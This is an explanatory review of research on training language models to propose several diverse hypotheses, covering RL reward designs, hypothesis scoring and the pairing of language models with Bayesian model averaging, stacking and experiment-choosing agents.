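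The reward without confidences doesn't favor putting the model's best answer first, since a correct diagnosis earns the same point in any position. This probably explains why training on sets didn't recover the lost accuracy.

Coding showed no such trade-off, and first-answer accuracy rose from 29% to 49%. One likely reason is that a model can earn several points in coding from a single good idea, whereas in diagnosis each additional point requires another disease. The study counts two programs as different if their structure differs, even if they use the same method. In one example, the model had to check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. Two of its three programs turned the numbers into text and compared the lengths, while the third repeatedly divided them by ten. So the reward in coding mostly encourages the model to understand the task, which also improves its first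 answer.

Training on single answers also did little for coding. When asked for three answers at once, the model trained that way got 35% of its first answers right, compared with 34% for the untrained model. Comparing the new method with that model therefore makes the new method look better than it is.

The new model also gave a wider range of diagnoses over many answers. Puri and colleagues collected 30 diagnoses for each of 5,000 medical cases. Ten sets of three from the new model contained about eight different diagnoses on average, compared with about four in 30 separate answers from the model trained on single answers. A set of three used 56% as much text as three separate answers.

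But a diagnosis counts as correct here if it appears on the dataset's list of plausible conditions, which had nine entries for the man coughing blood. A higher score therefore doesn't show that the model named the patient's actual disease more often. The third test is closer to the problem of missing hypotheses, because each question had one right answer and the researchers had removed some of the text needed to find it. After training on sets, the model's three answers included the right one 27% of the time, compared with 23% for the model trained on single answers when it wrote three at once.

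In that test, the model also tended to give its three answers confidences that added up to one, although all three were usually wrong. This left almost no probability for the catch-all hypothesis that the truth was something else, and the training didn't correct the problem.

### Scoring hypotheses without an answer key

Multi-Answer RL needs a list of correct answers for every training problem. Kaiyu He, who led the work on the IDEA scaffold, also led a project that does without one. In He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GEAR*, each problem gives a few inputs with their outputs, and each hypothesis is a short program that predicts the output for any input. A scoring program then measures three things:

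- Consistency: whether the hypothesis reproduces all the given outputs.
- Generalizability: the share of a large set of other inputs for which it makes a prediction.
- Diversity: how much the consistent hypotheses disagree about those other inputs.

For example, suppose the inputs 1, 10 and 100 all give the output 1. One hypothesis is that the output is always 1, and another is that the output is the input with its digits reversed. A table listing the three observed pairs is also consistent, but it predicts nothing about other inputs, so it scores badly on generalizability.

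GEAR measures diversity in two ways. The first, γ, is the average number of different predictions per input. For the inputs 10, 20 and 35, "always 1" predicts 1, 1 and 1, while reversing the digits gives 1, 2 and 53. That makes five different predictions for three inputs, so γ is 5/3. The other measure, β, is the average over all pairs of hypotheses of

1 − (predictions they share) / (different predictions they make in total),

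which is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8, in this case. Rewording a hypothesis doesn't raise either score.

A silly hypothesis can also score well. "Powers of ten give 1 and everything else gives 7" fits the data, predicts an output for every number and disagrees with the other hypotheses. He and colleagues therefore checked the scores against observations they had held back. In most settings, when two hypotheses both fit the data, the higher-scoring one was more likely to predict the held-back observations correctly, but this advantage tended to shrink as they added more of them.

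He and colleagues turned the scores into training data by collecting 50,340 hypotheses from nine models and pairing those written for the training problems. They chose the preferred hypothesis in each pair first by whether the program followed the required format, then by whether it was consistent, and, if both were consistent, by its combined score for generalizability and added diversity. They then trained three small models to make the preferred hypothesis more probable relative to the other, giving slightly more weight to whichever kind of preference a model was learning fastest.

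The next table compares the models' performance on new problems before and after training, with three hypotheses per problem. An answer counts as correct if it predicts the hidden observations.

| Model | Different predictions per input (γ) | First hypothesis correct | Any of three correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 → 1.18 | 0.0% → 3.5% | 0.4% → 6.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.00 → 1.05 | 3.5% → 6.6% | 6.8% → 9.5% |
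| NextCoder 7B | 1.08 → 1.15 | 2.5% → 6.5% | 5.5% → 9.2% |

All three models improved, though from a very low level. He and colleagues describe the gains as transferring to established abduction benchmarks, but the new problems came from the same four benchmarks as the training problems. The results don't show whether the models would also find better explanations for a software fault or a patient's symptoms.

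Most of the improvement came from better first hypotheses rather than greater diversity. Before training, Qwen's second and third hypotheses solved another 3.3% of problems that its first had missed, and after training they solved another 2.9%. The figures for NextCoder are 3.0% and 2.7%.

Separate training runs each used only one kind of preference. Training Llama only to follow the format raised its score for any of three from 0.4% to 4.1%. Much of its gain therefore came from writing programs that could run. Training only on the combined score slightly lowered the results for Qwen and NextCoder, to 6.5% and 4.9%. Training only on consistency raised their results to 8.6% and 8.0%, and the full mixture did a little better. So rewarding diversity may help a model that also learns to fit the evidence, but rewarding diversity alone did not help Qwen or NextCoder.

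### Giving rare answers more credit

To counter collapse, Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by the probability that the model gives that answer, a method they call inverse probability scaling. They estimate the probability from a group of answers to the same problem.

Suppose a group of eight answers contains appendicitis five times, a kidney stone once and wrong diagnoses twice. Under the ordinary reward, appendicitis earns five points in total and the kidney stone earns one. With the scaling, each appendicitis answer earns 1 ÷ (5/8) = 1.6 points and the kidney stone answer earns 8. Both diagnoses now earn 8 points in total, so appendicitis no longer earns more for being more common. The training aims for a distribution in which each answer's probability is proportional to its reward, which here means 50% for each accepted diagnosis.

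On the three original HypoSpace tasks, the method led to higher recovery than ordinary training with the widely used algorithm GRPO: 43.9% against 16.0% on the causal graphs, 90.0% against 31.6% on the blocks, and 60.7% against 9.5% on the inheritance rules. FlowRL, an earlier method with a similar aim, did about as badly as GRPO.

These are the largest coverage gains from any of these training methods, but their size depends on the settings. The 43.9% is the best result from 15 combinations of group size and scaling cap, and the worst was 17.6%. The inheritance score may also include rules that differ only in wording.

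The method requires identifying which answers are the same, which is easy for graphs and hard for explanations in ordinary English. If every answer in a group is worded slightly differently, each looks equally rare and the scaling has no effect. Making probability proportional to reward can also keep the model producing poor explanations. If one explanation gets a reward of 1 and ten mediocre ones get 0.5 each, the best one's target probability is only one sixth.

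*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) matches a target distribution more directly. For each group of answers, it calculates target shares that rise with the reward and compares them with the shares the model currently gives those answers. It adds the average squared difference to the ordinary training as a penalty. This penalizes a model for giving a good answer too small a share, even if it already has another good answer.

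They tested the new method on puzzles presented with pictures, such as finding a short route through several cities. Their quality score compares each solution with one from a conventional program and gives invalid solutions zero. The new method scored 43.1%, compared with 38.4% for GRPO. Two versions of GRPO with pass@k rewards produced valid solutions more often than ordinary GRPO, one slightly and the other clearly, but their quality scores were lower, at 33.3% and 34.8%. The results show that the new method found better solutions, but not whether it considered more of them, because the study didn't count how many different solutions each model found.

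### New explanations or likelier ones?

A model that lists the right explanation only after training may have been able to produce it before, but rarely. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) says it is unresolved whether reinforcement learning teaches new reasoning.

The usual test gives the model many attempts at each problem, before and after training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports such a comparison for Qwen3-14B. Training raised the model's success rate with one attempt by 2.1 percentage points, but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. The model had become more reliable on problems it could already solve. The paper concludes that this kind of training "does not expand" what a model can do, which is a strong conclusion to draw from this comparison.

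Outside help during training may change the result. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) first sampled each model repeatedly to find the limit of what it could solve. It then added guidance from a teacher on problems near or beyond that limit, and used reinforcement learning to consolidate the new reasoning. Success improved whether the models had one attempt at a problem or 256.

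Even 256 attempts may be too few to show that an explanation is new. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average, it has a 28% chance of failing all 256. Training could then raise its success rate from 0.5% to 50% and appear to have created an ability the model already had.

A better test would use cases whose true explanation is known. Researchers would have the untrained model attempt each case perhaps 10,000 times, with a prompt that asks for several explanations. They would set aside the cases in which the right explanation never appeared, train the model on other cases, and then test it on the ones set aside. If the trained model named the right explanation within a few attempts, the training would have added something the untrained model effectively lacked. If the untrained model had already named it five or ten times, the training would only have made it more likely.

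The studies of Multi-Answer RL and GEAR can't settle this, because they compared at most 30 answers per problem. The methods differ, though, in whether they could add a new explanation. Multi-Answer RL and inverse probability scaling directly reinforce only answers that the model writes during training. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* proposes a remedy with the same limit. The remedy stores one example of each correct solution the model finds and trains on all of them equally often. This made the models more accurate and more varied, but the method, in the paper's words, "retains only what sampling finds".

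That study drew 16 answers to each problem in each of eight rounds, or 128 per problem. An explanation with a one-in-1,000 chance per answer would probably never appear, and so never be rewarded directly. Learning from other problems could still make it more likely.

GEAR is more likely to teach a small model kinds of explanation it would hardly ever write itself, because its training pairs include hypotheses from OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini, which were much better at the task than the three small models. The same approach can't help the strongest model available unless people or experiments supply the missing explanations.

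## Can a language model supply the hypotheses that a statistical method lacks?

Bayes' rule can only weigh hypotheses already on a list. A language model can write new ones but often judges them poorly, so several research groups have combined the two. The language model writes candidate explanations as sentences or programs, and a statistical procedure weighs them against data. In the best test so far, this approach found good laws for many simulated reactions that a fixed list of textbook laws didn't cover.

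### Scoring guesses written in English

Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, built an early system of this kind to model how people learn concepts. In one task, a person sees a few numbers from a hidden category, such as 16, 8, 2 and 64, and judges which other numbers up to 100 belong to it. The system does the task in three steps:

1. A language model reads the numbers and writes up to 100 descriptions, such as "powers of two" or "even numbers".
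2. A language model translates each description into a short program that lists the numbers it covers.
3. Bayes' rule combines a prior for each description with the probability of the examples under it.

The third step favours narrow categories. There are seven powers of two up to 100 and 50 even numbers, so a random draw produces any given example with probability 1/7 if the category is "powers of two" and 1/50 if it is "even numbers". Four examples are therefore (50/7)⁴, or about 2,600, times more likely under "powers of two".

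With 50 to 100 proposals, the system came close to people's average judgments, whereas an earlier Bayesian model of the task used more than 5,000 hypotheses. The match was poor when the system generated categories without using the examples. Ellis notes that the calculation is a good approximation only if the proposals include most of the hypotheses that should have a high probability.

### Alternating proposals with experiments

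Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning*, let the system gather its own evidence in Zendo, a game in which a player builds arrangements of coloured blocks to discover a hidden rule. Their algorithm keeps a small pool of possible rules in English. After each experiment, GPT-4 Turbo rewrites the rules that fit the evidence worst, and a statistical step updates the probability of each rule in the pool. The language model then suggests several new arrangements, and the algorithm builds the one whose result should change the probabilities most.

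After seven experiments, the best version classified an average of 6.55 out of eight new arrangements correctly, compared with 5.26 for people and 4.60 for the language model playing alone. The language model was useful for proposing rules, but not for proposing experiments. When it chose the experiments itself, the score fell to 4.72, below the 5.84 for random experiments. When the algorithm made the final choice, randomly suggested experiments worked as well as the language model's suggestions.

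A small pool of hypotheses can lose a good one. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026) gave a later version of the system the numbers 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36 and 39 one at a time. Like people, it tended to settle on "numbers around 30", although every number except 31 is a multiple of three. When 31 came near the end, both people and the system favoured multiples of three. A reasoner that weighed every hypothesis against all the data would reach the same answer in either order. Sensitivity to order makes the system a better model of human thinking, but it would be a fault in a diagnostic agent.

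### Large Language Bayes

Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, applied the idea to data analysis, where each hypothesis is a complete statistical model. The method has four steps:

1. The user describes the problem, the type of data and the quantity to predict in ordinary language.
2. A language model reads this description, but not the data, and writes many candidate models as programs.
3. Ordinary software discards the programs that don't run and fits the rest to the data. It also estimates each model's marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over the model's unknown parameters.
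4. The software averages the models' predictions, weighting each model in proportion to its marginal likelihood:

prediction = Σₙ wₙ × (prediction of model *n*), where wₙ ∝ P(data | model *n*).

The formula has no separate prior. The kinds of program that the language model writes more often appear more often in the sum, so the model's output distribution acts as the prior.

In one problem, a user had recorded the weather for 22 days and wanted to know whether it would rain on the next. It had rained on eight of those days, including the last three. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 1,024 programs, of which 960 ran. Many treated the days as independent and put the probability of rain at about 36%. A plain average of all the programs gave 57%, while the weighted average gave 79%, because most of the weight went to one program that linked the weather across several days. A user who had asked for a single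 program would probably not have got that one.

Even thousands of programs may not be enough. In a harder problem, about the density of gold along a rod, only 71 of 16,384 programs ran on the larger dataset. Domke also shows that the method needs many more samples when the language model rarely writes the kind of program that the data support.

A good program can also get too little weight because of how the language model wrote it. Marginal likelihoods are hard to calculate, so the method uses a lower bound, which can be looser for one version of a model than for another. Xu (2026), in *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant*, compared two mathematically equivalent programs for data from eight schools. One drew each school's effect directly from a normal distribution, and the other drew a standard normal value and then rescaled it. Under the published procedure, the second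 got up to 1.9 times the weight of the first, and up to 8.9 times in a similar problem with 64 groups. A factor of two can change which of two closely matched models gets more weight, though it rarely matters when the data favour one model by a million to one. Xu's remedy is to generate equivalent versions of each program and use the tightest bound among them.

### Two wrong models that predict better together

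Giving one program most of the weight is reasonable if that program is true. In the M-open setting, where every candidate is false, the weighted average still tends to put nearly all its weight on the candidate closest to the truth, as Berk's theorem predicts.

Suppose a website runs on two servers. A load balancer, which distributes the requests, sends 60% of them to a healthy server that answers quickly 90% of the time. It sends the other 40% to a faulty server that answers quickly 20% of the time. Overall, 62% of requests get a quick answer. An engineer who doesn't know that there are two servers considers two models:

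- The site is healthy, and 90% of answers are quick.
- The database is overloaded, and 20% of answers are quick.

After 100 typical requests, with 62 quick answers and 38 slow ones, the odds in favour of "healthy" are (0.9/0.2)⁶² × (0.1/0.8)³⁸, or about 1.5 million to 1. Bayesian averaging therefore predicts that 90% of future answers will be quick. But a mixture with 60% of the weight on "healthy" and 40% on "overloaded" predicts 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62%, which is the observed rate. The geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the actual results is 39% for "healthy", 34% for "overloaded" and 51% for the mixture.

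Stacking is a method for finding such weights. It leaves out one observation, fits each model to the rest, and records the probability that each model gives to the missing observation. After repeating this for every observation, it chooses the weights that maximise

Σᵢ ln [Σₖ wₖ P(xᵢ | the other observations, model *k*)],

where the weights wₖ can't be negative and must add up to one. The models' probabilities are combined before taking the logarithm, so a model earns weight by predicting observations that the others predict badly.

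*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) calls ordinary Bayesian averaging "flawed" in the M-open setting and recommends stacking instead. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (Le and Clarke, 2016) derives stacking from Bayesian decision theory, but the derivation doesn't strictly cover M-open problems.

Better predictions also don't identify the cause. The 60% weight in the example doesn't mean the site has a 60% chance of being healthy, and neither model includes the load balancer. An engineer who thought of the load balancer could check which server handled each request. They could then predict quick answers 90% of the time from one server and 20% of the time from the other, and repair the faulty one.

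### Stacking on disaster losses

In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested stacking on US government estimates of counties' yearly losses from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires. Qwen2.5 Coder 32B wrote 250 programs for each hazard. They fitted the usable programs to data from 20 counties and scored the combined predictions on 10 others. They also added a penalty that kept the stacking weights close to the original weights unless moving them improved predictions.

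The score in the table is the logarithm of the probability density the combined forecast assigned to the held-out losses, so a higher score is better.

| Hazard | Largest weights, averaging | Largest weights, stacking | Score, averaging | Score, stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 100% | 76%, 24% | −5.98 | −6.00 |
| Inland flood | 100% | 59%, 41% | −370.34 | −370.34 |
| Wildfire | 99.8% | 67%, 33% | −177.92 | −177.90 |

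Stacking spread the weight over more models but hardly changed the predictions. It moved 41% of the weight to a second program, but the flood scores are identical to two decimal places, so the two programs probably made nearly the same predictions. With so few counties, the test could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

The flood forecasts were also very poor. Even if −370 is the total for all ten counties, the average of −37 per county means the forecast gave at least some of the actual losses almost no probability. Neither weighting method corrected this, probably because no program with much weight allowed for such losses. Adding a better program would have helped more than improving the weights.

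### Asking for new mechanisms when none fits

In Large Language Bayes, the language model never learns how well its programs fitted the data. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, describes a system that adds this feedback. The agent, MDA, looks for the equations that govern an experiment:

1. It fits each candidate equation to the data and weights the candidates by how well they fit, with a penalty for extra parameters.
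2. It runs the experiment on which the weighted candidates disagree most.
3. It checks the leading candidate's predictions against the data.
4. If the errors are too large, it asks a language model for new mechanisms, supplying the observations and often the current candidates' errors. It fits the new candidates to all the data and drops the ones with the lowest weights.

The main test used 57 simulated enzyme reactions, in which the agent could vary seven conditions, including temperature, acidity and the concentrations of several substances. MDA began with three measurements, nine textbook laws and up to 12 more laws from GPT-5.6 Luna. Murphy compared it with a version that could use only the nine textbook laws. Nine of the reactions followed one of the textbook laws, and for these, both versions predicted new measurements accurately enough to pass in every run after 15 measurements. For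 the other 48, the version with the language model had a pass rate 39.6 percentage points higher, and its typical prediction error was about 1/28 as large.

This comparison is strong evidence that a language model can supply useful hypotheses that a statistical method lacks. Both versions weighed candidates and chose experiments in the same way, and the language model helped only where the textbook list was incomplete. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the first 12 proposals and how much from the later requests. In one run, poor fits triggered requests after 6 and 15 measurements, and a law from the second request sharply reduced the error.

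After 25 measurements, MDA passed in 78% of runs, compared with 16% for LLM-AutoSciLab, which combines a language model with an automated search for formulas. But passing only requires accurate predictions. For one reaction, MDA passed with the true law multiplied by three unnecessary factors. For another, MDA failed after choosing a law that levels off, although the true rate kept rising with concentration.

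MDA can also propose hidden causes, which the 2024 Zendo algorithm could not do. In a simulation of diabetes patients, MDA received only noisy measurements of glucose and insulin. For one patient, it added hidden quantities to represent the lingering effect of past insulin and a delay in the glucose sensor. Across the 30 simulated patients, it predicted glucose after new meals and insulin doses better than the competing methods.

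The agent can still fail to notice that a mechanism is missing. It chooses experiments on which its candidates disagree, so if none of them includes acidity, it has no reason to vary it. In the enzyme task, its check uses the median error, so one surprising result among many good fits may not trigger a request. The agent can also drop a law that later data would have supported. Because it has no catch-all hypothesis, a weight of 99% means only that a law is far ahead of the others on the list.

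### Explanations that are hard to propose or to score

All these systems depend on the language model to propose a hypothesis close to the truth. Piriyakulkij and colleagues acknowledge that their approach "cannot learn what pretrained models do not already understand". Feedback about errors can make a rare proposal more likely, but the statistical step can't select a mechanism that the language model never proposes.

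The language used to write the hypotheses also matters. The Zendo rule "the majority of blocks is red" is simple in English, but researchers couldn't express it in a formal language that others had designed for the game. In the number task, English descriptions matched people's judgments better than hypotheses written directly in Python. Programs are better for exact relations, such as a rate law or the rules of a board game, and they make it easy to calculate what a hypothesis predicts.

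In ordinary diagnosis, a language model can easily write "the laptop's clock is wrong", but Bayes' rule also needs the probability of each observation if that is true. Unlike a rate law with a stated amount of noise, a sentence about a clock doesn't provide these probabilities. One option is to ask a language model for them. Piriyakulkij and colleagues did this for a shopping assistant, because a program usually can't decide whether a customer's answer fits a product. The weights of the hypotheses then depend on the language model's judgment, so the statistical step no longer provides an independent check.
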